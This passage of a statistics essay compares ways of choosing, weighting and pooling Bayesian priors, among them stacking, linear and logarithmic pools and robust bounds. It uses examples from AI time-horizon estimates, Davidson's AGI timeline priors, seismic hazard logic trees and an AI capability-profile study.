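The objection is strongest against priors that nobody believes. A prior with a standard deviation of 100 doublings gives about a one-in-three chance to time horizons longer than the age of the universe, and it should get little weight. A standard deviation of 3 doublings is still vague, but someone might believe it, since it puts 95% of the probability between about 8 minutes and 470 hours. The narrow prior outweighs it by only 2.2 to 1. *Bayesian inference* (2024) recommends reserving model averaging for problems where the analyst can give strong reasons for the priors, and especially for their ranges,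 or can study how the results depend on them. One way to study that dependence is to plot the marginal-likelihood comparison over a range of prior widths, as *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* (2018) proposes.

### Why stacking has trouble with priors

Stacking avoids marginal likelihoods. The analyst leaves out one data point, fits every candidate to the rest and records the probability each candidate gave to the missing point. After doing this for all n points, she chooses the weights wₖ (none negative, adding up to one) that maximise

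(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, k)

where yᵢ is the point left out, y₋ᵢ is the rest of the data and k is the candidate.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for combining different statistical models, and their simulations support this recommendation. In one, the data came from a normal distribution centred on 3.4, and the eight candidates were normal distributions centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian model averaging put all its weight on the candidate centred on 3. Stacking kept weight on more than one candidate and predicted new data better, except in very small samples. In another simulation, the candidates included the true statistical model, a regression with 15 variables. Most methods identified it with enough data, but Bayesian model averaging did not, because of the priors on the regression coefficients.

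A grid of priors is a different problem because all its settings share one statistical model, and their posteriors converge as data accumulate. The updated weights also do not concentrate entirely on one setting. With unlimited data pointing to 8 hours, they would settle at about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and by then the choice of setting would no longer matter.

Yao and colleagues count it as an advantage that stacking is not sensitive to the prior, but this is a problem for an assessor who wants to compare priors. Each setting is fitted to the rest of the data before it predicts the left-out point, and that fitting has already made the settings' predictions more alike.

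In the invented example, the settings differ little in the predictions that stacking compares. Suppose the test estimate is the average of 25 results, each with a standard error of 5 doublings, which gives the original standard error of 1. When fitted to 24 of them, the low, middle and high settings predict the missing result with centres near 2, 3 and 4, each with a standard deviation of about 5. Over all 25 results, the middle setting's total log score is about 0.5 higher than the low setting's, with a standard error of about 1. Their log marginal likelihoods differ by 1. With ten times as much data, the difference in stacking's log score shrinks to less than 0.2, while the difference in log marginal likelihood grows to 1.8, because the marginal likelihood includes predictions made before the data outweighed the prior.

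Stacking would still produce weights, but they would mean little. The middle setting would get nearly all the weight if the 25 results happened to scatter slightly less than expected, and almost none if they scattered slightly more, in which case the low and high settings would get about half each. An assessor with a grid of priors is better off with updated weights, provided she can defend the widths of the priors.

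### The weights hidden in the grid

The assessor implicitly assigns weights when she chooses the grid. Any setting she leaves out gets zero weight, regardless of the results. The spacing of the included settings also matters, because weighting them equally amounts to using a hyperprior that is denser where the settings are closer together.

Suppose she wants six prior centres from 2 to 32 hours. If she spaces them evenly in hours, they are 2, 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32, and four are above 8 hours. If she spaces them evenly in log-hours, they are about 2, 3.5, 6, 11, 18 and 32, and three are above 8 hours. With equal weights, the average of the posterior means is 8 hours for the log-spaced grid and 10 hours for the hour-spaced one, so updating doesn't remove the effect of the spacing. The 95% interval is about 2.2 to 30 hours for the log-spaced grid and about 2.4 to 33 hours for the hour-spaced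 one. The finer the grid, the closer it comes to a uniform distribution on the chosen scale. A uniform distribution over hours from 2 to 32 puts 80% of its probability above 8 hours, compared with 50% for a uniform distribution over log-hours.

Near-duplicates have the same effect. If a colleague adds a second high setting to the original three, the high view's share rises from a third to a half under equal weights, and from 21% to 35% under updated weights. Yao and colleagues showed this problem by adding copies of one candidate to their list of eight. Under Bayesian model averaging, the copies increased that candidate's total weight and made the averaged predictions worse. Stacking was unaffected apart from numerical noise. They mention a remedy called a dilution prior, which gives less starting weight to candidates that resemble one another.

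An assessor can also avoid the problem by starting with the hyperprior. She first decides how probable it is that the right centre lies above 8 hours, or above 32, and then chooses grid points and weights that reproduce those probabilities. The grid then only approximates the hyperprior she has stated, so adding points changes the accuracy of the approximation rather than her beliefs.

### Weighted priors in a forecast of AGI

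*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecasts when someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), almost entirely from weighted priors. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His central estimate was a probability of about 8% by the end of 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

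He treated AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. In the simplest version a trial is a calendar year, starting with 1956, when the field began. The first-trial probability, written 1/γ, is the chance of success in the first trial. After n failures, the chance for the next trial falls to

1 / (γ + n/α)

The number of virtual successes, α, controls how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the chance of success starts at 1/100. After 100 failures, it is 1/200 if α is 1 and 1/110 if α is 10.

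Davidson mostly used α = 1 and a central first-trial probability of 1/300. After 64 failed years, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failed years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%.

The first-trial probability influenced the answer more than any other input. Davidson looked at comparable efforts, including 11 ambitious research goals that had taken a median of 75 years, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, though he called the supporting arguments "fairly weak". He rejected the textbook choice of 1/2, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, because it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years.

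Other definitions of a trial gave higher answers. The central figure is 8% if each 1% increase in the total research effort so far counts as a trial, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems does. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each of the three definitions a starting weight of 30% and left 10% for AGI being impossible. He says he set these weights "using intuition". He then updated them to account for nobody having built AGI by 2020.

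One of his smaller calculations shows how updating changes the weights. It treats each calendar year as a trial and starts with equal weights on three first-trial probabilities. The marginal likelihood of each is the probability of 64 years of failure under that setting.

| First-trial probability | Marginal likelihood | Starting weight | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
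| 1/10 | 12% | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 33% | 36% | 9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

The average chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with fixed weights and 5.4% with updated weights. The backwards derivation shows that a forecaster who still gives each row a weight of one third in 2020 is reasoning as if she had started out 75% confident in the first-trial probability of 1/10. That first-trial probability implies a 50% chance of AGI within nine years of 1956.

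Davidson first thought that fixed weights might be better, but changed his mind because they lead to contradictory bets. In his example, a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and Alex gives each possibility a fixed weight of 50%. Alex must therefore think there is at least a 50% chance of hearing nothing in three presses. But if he works press by press without changing his weights, he gives each press a 75% chance of silence, so the chance of three silent presses is only 0.75³, or about 42%. Someone could use the two answers to sell him bets that are certain to lose money. Updating the weights after each silent press removes the contradiction.

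Updating the weights affects the forecast less than the choice of settings does, though. With equal starting weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the two ends of the preferred range, updating lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. Choosing one end instead of the other changes that chance by a factor of six.

The ends of Davidson's range, 1% and 18%, come from two further sets of inputs. The low set uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, gives no weight to computing power, and gives 20% to AGI being impossible. The high set uses 1/100, gives more weight to research effort and computing power, and mostly counts trials from 2000. He considered both sets extreme because each shifts several inputs in the same direction. He gave no probability that the true value lies between the two results, so the range is not a credible interval, although he once calls it a confidence interval.

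The forecast is more than five years old, and later ones have mostly put AGI much earlier. According to Epoch AI, the forecast's central version did not reach a 50% chance of AGI until after 2100. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, assuming AGI arrives this century. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027, but Lee objects that nobody will be able to score the prediction because it doesn't define AGI.

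Forecasts have also moved in both directions within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in 2025 in which AGI arrived in 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group later judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as expected and moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for a narrower milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasts had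 underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

Davidson's weights could not have reflected these changes, because he deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems could do. Only the years without AGI updated the weights, and each one shifted weight toward the more pessimistic settings. He calculated that if there was no AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

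## Pooling the results or reporting their range

After choosing weights, the assessor still needs a rule for combining the posteriors. So far she has averaged their probabilities, but other rules applied to the same posteriors and weights give ranges as narrow as 3 to 21 hours or as wide as 1.5 to 42 hours. To compare these rules, suppose she gives each of her three settings a fixed weight of one third.

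### Four rules applied to the same posteriors

The linear pool averages probabilities across the settings at a fixed horizon. The chance that the horizon is below 8 hours is 92% under the low setting, 50% under the middle one and 8% under the high one, so the pooled chance is 50%. Repeating this at every horizon gives the mixture with an interval of about 2 to 33 hours.

Quantile averaging takes the horizon at the same probability in each distribution and averages those horizons. The upper ends of the three 95% intervals are x = 3.39, 4.39 and 5.39, or about 10, 21 and 42 hours. Their average is x = 4.39, or 21 hours. The lower ends average to x = 1.61, or 3 hours.

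The logarithmic pool multiplies the posteriors after raising each to the power of its weight, then rescales the result:

pooled density ∝ q₁(x)^w₁ × q₂(x)^w₂ × q₃(x)^w₃

Each posterior in the example is proportional to e^(−(x − m)²), with m equal to 2, 3 or 4. With weights of one third, the exponent of the product is minus

[(x − 2)² + (x − 3)² + (x − 4)²]/3 = (x − 3)² + 2/3

Rescaling removes the constant 2/3 and leaves a normal curve with mean 3 and variance 0.5, which is exactly the middle setting's posterior.

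The envelope involves no averaging. It runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, or about 1.5 to 42 hours.

| Rule | Range | Range with outer prior centres at 1 and 64 hours | Chance that the horizon exceeds 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | about 2 to 33 hours | about 1.4 to 46 hours | 2.7% |
| Logarithmic pool | about 3 to 21 hours | about 3 to 21 hours | 0.2% |
| Quantile averaging | about 3 to 21 hours | about 3 to 21 hours | 0.2% |
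| Envelope | about 1.5 to 42 hours | about 1.1 to 59 hours | 0.001% to 7.9% |

The logarithmic pool and quantile averaging agree here only because the posteriors are normal curves of equal width. If the assessor instead combines the two posteriors from the narrow and wide priors centred on 8 hours, with variances of 0.2 and 0.8, the linear pool gives about 3 to 22 hours, quantile averaging 3.2 to 20, and the logarithmic pool 3.7 to 17.

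The result of quantile averaging also depends on the scale. Averaging the original endpoints in hours rather than in doublings gives 3.6 to 24 hours instead of 3 to 21. The linear and logarithmic pools give the same answer on either scale.

### What each rule assumes about disagreement

When the posteriors have the same shape, quantile averaging leaves out the between-setting variance that the linear pool includes, so moving the outer settings to 1 and 64 hours does not change the quantile-averaged interval. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between the two methods should depend on why the predictions disagree. The linear pool suits predictions that describe different possible futures, all of which should stay in the answer, while quantile averaging suits predictions that are noisy versions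 of one correct distribution, since the noise should cancel.

The invented example could fit either description. If the low setting means "this is a minor refresh" and the high one means "this followed a much larger training run", the settings are rival accounts. Averaging the quantiles of those two alone would centre the estimate on 8 hours, which is neither account's central estimate. But if three colleagues extended the same trend by eye and got 2, 8 and 32 hours, their differences would look more like noise.

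The logarithmic pool has a property that the linear pool with fixed weights lacks. Because the weights add up to one, the likelihood appears exactly once in the product (leaving out constants):

[L(x)p₁(x)]^w₁ × [L(x)p₂(x)]^w₂ × [L(x)p₃(x)]^w₃ = L(x) × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × p₃(x)^w₃

Pooling the posteriors therefore gives the same result as pooling the priors and updating once. The assessor's published distribution no longer implies an odd starting belief, as it did when she kept equal weights in a linear pool. But her three priors collapse into the middle one before she looks at any test results, so she loses the linear pool's protection against picking the wrong setting. Also, if any prior puts zero probability on some values, such as horizons above 16 hours, the logarithmic pool does too, even if the other priors don't.

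For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool averages the log odds. A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, gives the example of two experts who assign an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. Averaging the log odds gives about 3.2%, while averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The post recommends averaging the probabilities when someone has no idea which expert to trust. The assessor is in a similar position if she regards her prior settings as rival accounts.

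### Evidence from pooled forecasts

Researchers have compared these rules mostly on forecasts from different people or statistical models. The central theoretical result is that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) credit Stephen Hora with proving this in 2004. They extend the result to any number of forecasts and show that the pool is too wide.

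Their proof uses each outcome's position in a forecast, which is the probability the forecast gave to lower values. If that probability was 90%, the position is 0.9. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome's position in a linear pool is the weighted average of its positions in the separate forecasts. Averaging positions that differ pulls them towards the middle, so outcomes land in the pool's tails too rarely.

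Pooling calibrated forecasts can produce one that is much too wide. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, A and B, each with a standard normal distribution. One forecaster sees only A and issues a normal forecast centred on A with variance 1. The other sees only B and does the same with B. Both are calibrated. Their equal linear pool has an average variance of 1.5, but the squared error of its centre averages only 0.5. Quantile averaging gives a variance of 1, which is still too wide. Someone who knew both A and B could add them and have no error.

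Real forecasts are often too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan think the linear pool does well in practice partly because its extra width offsets this overconfidence. Statisticians have also devised versions that adjust the pool's spread. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes one, the beta-transformed linear pool, whose adjustment the analyst can estimate by maximum likelihood. Doing so requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which an assessor of a new AI model seldom has.

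The empirical evidence on quantile averaging is mixed. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared it with the linear pool in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013). The two averages have the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance. On forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average did better whether the linear pool was too narrow or too wide. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found less favourable results in 49 studies of expert judgement. A test at the 5% level would reject the statistical accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of them, and chance alone would produce only two or three rejections. Economic forecasters work largely from the same published figures, so their disagreements may be closer to noise than those among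 Cooke's experts.

Howerton and colleagues tested the distinction on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. Four epidemic models predicted the total number of cases over a year and the number in the worst week. In one set-up, two of the models assumed that immunity fades and two that it lasts, so the predictions of total cases clustered around 500 to 1,000 and 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept both clusters, but quantile averaging moved the upper one to between 1,000 and 1,500, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes. Fading immunity hardly affected predictions for the worst week, which differed mainly because the models assumed different rates of spread. Quantile averaging scored better on 54% of those outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates. Howerton and colleagues generated the outcomes from the same kind of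 model that made the predictions, so the results illustrate the two assumptions but don't show which holds more often in real outbreaks.

They also added a fifth model with an extreme assumption, then tried discarding the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging. For the worst week, this trimming improved the linear pool on 69% of outcomes. On a grid of three settings, trimming would leave only the middle one, so the assessor would again get 3 to 21 hours.

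### Why posteriors are not separate forecasters

These results apply only partly to a grid of priors. The theorem about calibrated forecasts applies only when the forecasts differ and are all calibrated for the same cases. Forecasters with different information, such as A and B, can meet this condition. The assessor's three posteriors use identical test results, and their means are always spaced one doubling apart. If one setting is right on average for a group of AI models, the other two are off by one or two doublings. At most one of the three can be calibrated, so she cannot use the theorem to show that her linear pool is too wide.

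Her linear pool can still be too wide or too narrow, depending on where the true horizons lie. The wisdom-of-crowds argument for averaging relies on separate forecasters' mistakes partly cancelling, so it doesn't transfer well to prior settings, which all share any error in the tests.

Unlike someone who pools outside forecasts, the assessor knows why she included each setting. Gneiting and Ranjan describe combining the underlying information as the theoretically best strategy, but it is usually impossible because forecasters reveal only their conclusions. If the assessor's high setting rests on a credible report of a larger training run, she can use that report and last year's trend together to build one prior, rather than treat them as two separate forecasts. Pooling makes more sense for doubts she can't resolve that way.

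### Reporting the lowest and highest answers

An assessor who has no good basis for weighting the priors can report a range instead. In robust Bayesian analysis, which the statistician James Berger did much to develop, she chooses a class of acceptable priors and reports the lowest and highest answers they give. Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability goes further by allowing a range of probabilities to describe someone's belief completely, even if that person has no exact probability in mind.

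Across the grid of three settings, the posterior mean ranges from 4 to 16 hours, and the probability of a horizon above 32 hours ranges from 0.001% to 7.9%. Under each setting, the envelope of 1.5 to 42 hours has a probability of at least 97.5%, so the same is true under every weighted average of the settings. The envelope is still not a 95% credible interval, because the assessor has no single distribution to summarize. If she only wants a range with at least 95% probability under every setting, about 1.8 to 36 hours is enough.

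Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues against exact weights in the assessment of natural hazards, where records of extreme events are often too short to validate the models. Following Richard Bradley and colleagues, Zanetti argues that people who struggle to put an exact probability on an event should find it no easier to put one on a model being correct, which counts against the defence that exact weights merely record what experts believe. If the weights are instead defended as translations of looser judgements, the translation is partly arbitrary and affects the result. An assessor who thinks the high setting is "somewhat more plausible" than the others might give it a weight of 40% or 50% and split the rest equally. The pooled chance of a horizon above 32 hours is 3.2% with the first weight and 4.0% with the second.

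The usual objection to reporting bounds is that they are useless when the class of priors is broad. If the assessor allows a standard deviation of 1 and any centre, the posterior mean can be any number, because it is halfway between the prior's centre and the test estimate. Allowing every possible prior is even worse, since data cannot change a prior that puts all its probability on one value.

Robust Bayesians reply that the class should contain only priors someone could reasonably hold. One common construction keeps most of the probability on a base prior and lets the rest follow any distribution. Suppose the assessor keeps 90% on the middle setting and frees the other 10%. The chance of a horizon above 32 hours is highest if the free 10% sits just above 32 hours, where the likelihood is greatest among horizons that long. It is lowest if the free 10% sits at 8 hours, where the likelihood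 peaks. Bayes' rule then gives bounds of 0.2% and 2.3%, a useful range even though the class contains infinitely many priors, some of them bizarre. The critic can answer that the assessor has only replaced one arbitrary choice with another, because freeing 50% instead of 10% raises the upper bound to 16%.

Zanetti proposes using a broader class when more is at stake. The proposal builds on work by Brian Hill and Bradley, in which the expert states a series of nested sets of probabilities, with more confidence in the larger sets. A decision with more at stake needs a larger set. In the invented example, the smallest set could contain only the middle setting, which gives a 0.2% chance of a horizon above 32 hours. A larger set that includes prior centres from 4 to 16 hours gives 0.02% to 1.7%, and one with centres from 2 to 32 hours gives the full range of 0.001% to 7.9%. The assessor doesn't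 have to choose exact weights, but somebody still has to decide which set each decision needs.

A stranger objection is that new information can widen the bounds whatever it turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin out of the assessor's sight, so her probability of heads is exactly 50%. Her probability that an AI company used a larger training run is anywhere from 10% to 90%. The colleague, who knows both facts, tells her that the statements "the coin landed heads" and "the run was larger" are either both true or both false. Her probability of heads now equals her probability of a larger run, so it too is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If he had told her that exactly one statement was true, her probability of heads would equal her probability that the run was not larger, which is also anywhere from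 10% to 90%. A cautious assessor might therefore prefer not to hear a free and truthful message before betting on the coin.

Defenders of imprecise probability reply that the updating is correct. The message linked a well-understood coin to a poorly understood fact, so someone 90% sure of a larger run should become 90% sure of heads. An exact prior of 50% on the larger run would have kept the chance of heads at 50%, but only by leaving out the ignorance about the run. The critic's point about refusing free information is still awkward for anyone who judges each option by its worst case.

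Dilation requires the range to widen under every possible result, which is rarer than widening after one particular result. In the earlier example with priors of 5% and 30%, modest evidence widened the gap between the two probabilities. If that evidence appears 60% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 20% when it is false, its absence gives posteriors of about 3% and 18%, which narrows the gap from 25 points to 15. The posterior means in the time-horizon example never dilate, because the tests cut their range from four doublings to two whatever the results are.

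### Mean or fractiles in earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers have argued for decades about whether to publish an average or a range. They usually use a logic tree to estimate seismic hazard, the annual probability that shaking at a site exceeds a given level. Each branching point in the tree is a modelling choice, such as whether to represent individual faults, and each option has a weight. Each complete path through the tree gives one hazard estimate. The mean hazard is the weighted average of these probabilities, which is a linear pool. Fractiles show the spread of the estimates. The estimates below the 84th fractile, for example, carry 84% of the total weight. A logic tree is broader than a grid of priors because its paths can reflect different interpretations of the evidence as well as different assumptions about unknown numbers.

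McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) that when a decision needs a single hazard estimate, the mean is always preferable to a fractile, partly because it fits cost-benefit analysis. In the time-horizon example, suppose extra safeguards cost 1 unit, and going without them costs 50 units if the horizon exceeds 32 hours. The expected loss from going without is 50 times the probability, or about 0.0005, 0.12 and 3.9 units under the three settings. The average is 1.35, so the safeguards are worth buying. Someone who used the median setting would expect a loss of 0.12 and skip them. Only the mean probability matters for this decision, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

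In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva count Roger Musson's 2005 work among the defenses of the mean, and Abrahamson and Bommer's work from the same year among those that describe hazard with percentiles. The defenders of the mean think that using percentiles abandons probability. Marzocchi and colleagues favor the full distribution and give a coin example to explain why. Tim has two coins that land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom has three that do so 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins, the long-run frequency of heads is 54%. If they use the same unknown coin for every toss, the frequency is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, but never 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues think a site's hazard is like the single unknown coin, so the mean almost never equals the true frequency.

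Both sides are right about different questions. For one toss, 54% is the correct betting probability even if the coin never changes. But it is badly misleading for ten heads in a row. Raising 54% to the tenth power gives 0.2%, whereas averaging over the possible coins gives 2.7%, because nearly all the chance of ten heads comes from the coins that favour heads. Running one AI system on thousands of jobs is like tossing the same coin repeatedly. If a company is uncertain of the system's failure rate, failures are likely to be either rarer or more frequent than the mean rate, and the mean alone doesn't show how frequent they could be.

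The mean also depends heavily on how much spread the analysts allow. Two American institutes assessed the same nuclear sites around 1990 and got broadly similar median hazard curves, but one institute's fractiles were wider, which made its mean hazard significantly higher (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026, *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*). In the time-horizon example, the mean chance of exceeding 32 hours is more than ten times the median, almost entirely because of the high setting.

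Fractiles have a different weakness because they depend on how the analyst classifies her uncertainty. A National Academies panel gave the example of replacing evenly scattered random earthquakes with a set of faults whose positions are unknown. The mean hazard would stay about the same, but much more of the uncertainty would count as lack of knowledge, which is the part that fractiles display. The assessor could do the equivalent by combining her three priors into a single mixture prior. She would get the same posterior as from pooling with updated weights, but she would have only one setting and no range to report.

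Engineers assessing seismic hazard can average the probabilities of exceeding a given level of shaking, or they can fix the probability and average the corresponding levels of shaking, which are quantiles. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), suggested that averaging the levels of shaking may be more rational because engineers design for a chosen return period, the average time between exceedances.

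Practice varies with how the estimate will be used. *Characterizing Uncertainty in the Canadian National Seismic Hazard Model* reports that Canadian engineers rely on the mean for most designs, and calls for more attention to the upper fractiles. Leonard notes that Australia's 2019 guidelines for dams require the 85% and 95% fractiles. An analyst who feeds an estimate into a larger calculation often needs a single distribution, and *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* gives this as a reason for pooling in the context of medical cost-effectiveness. A regulator who wants assurance under every credible assumption needs the highest estimate. If the chance of a horizon above 32 hours must stay under 5%, the new AI model passes under the linear pool, which puts that chance at 2.7%, but fails under the high setting, which puts it at 7.9%.

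## Choosing and defending a prior

Pooling rules take the prior settings as given, but an assessor who can justify a single prior does not need to pool. To find one, she can question experts, learn the prior from comparable AI models, or choose a deliberately vague one. She can test any candidate by simulating data from it. If none of these methods gives a prior she trusts, she can limit herself to the few beliefs she can defend and work out the worst answer they allow.

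### Asking experts

Structured elicitation turns experts' judgements into a prior by a fixed procedure. The assessor defines the quantity, asks each expert separately for a central value and a range with a stated probability, and fits a probability distribution to the answers. Suppose an expert puts the new AI model's time horizon at 8 hours, with a 90% chance that it lies between 2 and 32 hours. Each end of the range is two doublings from the centre. In a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the prior's standard deviation is 2/1.645, or about 1.2 doublings.

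An expert can give good reasons for a range that is far too narrow, so a track record is a better defence of a prior than an explanation. The assessor could ask the same expert about AI models whose horizons she already knows. If the expert's 90% ranges contain the known horizon only half the time, the assessor should treat the expert's range of 2 to 32 hours as a 50% range, which implies a standard deviation of 3.0 doublings. The prior's share of the total weight then falls from 40% to 10%. This correction fails if the new AI model is harder to judge than the old ones. Asking a panel of experts doesn't help much if they all extend the same published trend.

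Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced the human experts with large language models. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise, to estimate doubts about an argument that an AI system cannot help much with cyberattacks. They value the method because it is reproducible and potentially more transparent than a human panel. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and language models trained on similar text probably share many of their mistakes.

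Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, work out how much of an AI system's error reaches the posterior when its predictions supply the prior. If the quantity is an average and the prior has γ times the weight of the data, then for large samples

error in the posterior's centre = γ/(1 + γ) × error in the AI system's average prediction

If the prior and the data have equal weight, a prediction that is 10 percentage points too high raises the estimate by 5 points. More data won't remove this error if the analyst increases the prior's weight in proportion. Choi and O'Hagan recommend comparing the predictions with some correctly labelled cases and correcting the predictions before building the prior. In their experiments, this reduced the bias and improved the coverage of the credible intervals. However, it requires labelled cases, and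 assessors usually turn to predictions because they have few of them.

### Learning the prior from comparable cases

A hierarchical model treats the new case as a member of a group and learns the prior from the other members. Suppose the test results of six earlier AI models differed from the trend's predictions with a sample variance of 1.5 doublings squared. If each test result had an error variance of 1, real differences between the AI models account for the remaining 0.5. The assessor can then centre her prior for the new AI model on the trend's prediction of 8 hours, with a variance of 0.5. The prior gets twice the weight of the tests, and the 95% credible interval is about 4 to 18 hours.

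That interval is narrower than any in the original grid, and this time the assessor can explain why. Her defence is that she had no reason, before testing, to expect the new AI model to beat the trend or fall short of it. A credible report of a much larger training run would undermine that defence, as would choosing the comparison group after seeing which AI models fit the trend.

Six cases are also too few to estimate the spread well. With a sample variance of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 9, so the variance of the real differences could be anywhere from 0 to 8. A full hierarchical analysis would put a hyperprior on that variance, and with so few cases the choice of hyperprior would affect the answer. The method works much better with dozens of comparable cases, which AI assessors seldom have.

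### A weakly informative prior for AI capabilities

A weakly informative prior is meant to rule out implausible values and otherwise have little effect on the estimate. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use one to score six AI systems on eight capabilities, such as language, planning and semantic memory (remembering facts). They rated each of 19,535 test questions from 0 to 5 for how heavily it draws on each capability. They then used a Bayesian analysis of each system's right and wrong answers to infer how high a demand it can meet on each capability.

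Each capability has a normal prior on a logarithmic scale, with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.8. On this scale a capability of 3 matches a demand of level 3, so the prior puts 95% of its probability between levels 1.4 and 4.6. Prunty and colleagues say they chose it to spread probability broadly over the range the questions cover "without strongly favouring a particular location".

The published estimates don't fit that description well. Of the 48 posterior means (six systems times eight capabilities), 21 lie outside the prior's central 95% range, where one would expect at most two or three. The 48 means run from −0.51 to 6.34, even though the prior has already pulled each one towards the middle. The averages for the eight capabilities alone have a standard deviation of 1.6, twice the prior's. This is prior-data conflict, meaning the data fall where the prior put little probability.

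The prior affects the estimate most when the questions are too easy to measure a system's ability. The AI model o4-mini scored 6.34 on semantic memory, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.40, although no question made a level 5 demand on any capability. If we treat the prior and likelihood as roughly normal, the prior supplied a quarter of the weight, and the score from the answers alone would be near 7.5.

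The prior's centre determines the overall level of the scores almost alone. The predicted chance of a right answer depends on the capabilities plus a constant shared by all six systems. Adding 1 to every capability and subtracting 1 from the constant changes no prediction, so the answers cannot determine the overall level. The 48 estimates average 3.01, close to the prior's centre of 3, and a prior centred on 4 would raise every score by about 1. Comparisons between systems would still hold, and Prunty and colleagues say readers should use the scores for such comparisons. But anyone who concludes that a system with a score of 4.25 can handle level 4 demands is relying on the prior's centre.

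Prunty and colleagues report no run with a different prior centre or width, so their results don't show how much the width matters. They did vary other choices, such as how far strong capabilities can make up for weak ones. In that check, Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the most suitable system for 17 of 18 work activities. They also tested whether the analysis could recover the known capabilities of 20 simulated systems, but drew those capabilities from the same prior. The simulated values lie between 1.08 and 4.60, and 18 of the 48 real estimates fall outside that range. A hierarchical model could learn the centre and width from many systems at once, but Prunty and colleagues leave that to future work.

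### Simulating data from the prior

An assessor can run a prior predictive check without any real results. She draws a value from the prior, simulates the test results it would produce, and repeats this many times. If a prior setting regularly produces absurd results, she discards it.

In the capability study, for example, the shared constant has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. For a question that makes a single demand at level 2, the log odds of a right answer are the constant plus the capability minus 2. Under the priors, these log odds have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5.1. The priors therefore give a 37% chance that a system gets such questions right less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, which is strange for fairly ordinary questions. This does little harm when each system answers more than 19,000 questions, but it could matter if each answered only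 20.

Passing the check is a weak defence of a prior, because very different priors can generate similar-looking data. The check is also no longer independent of the data if the assessor sees the real results first and calls a setting absurd because it disagrees with them. It is also weak when the event of interest is too rare to show up in the tests.

### No failures in 200 trials

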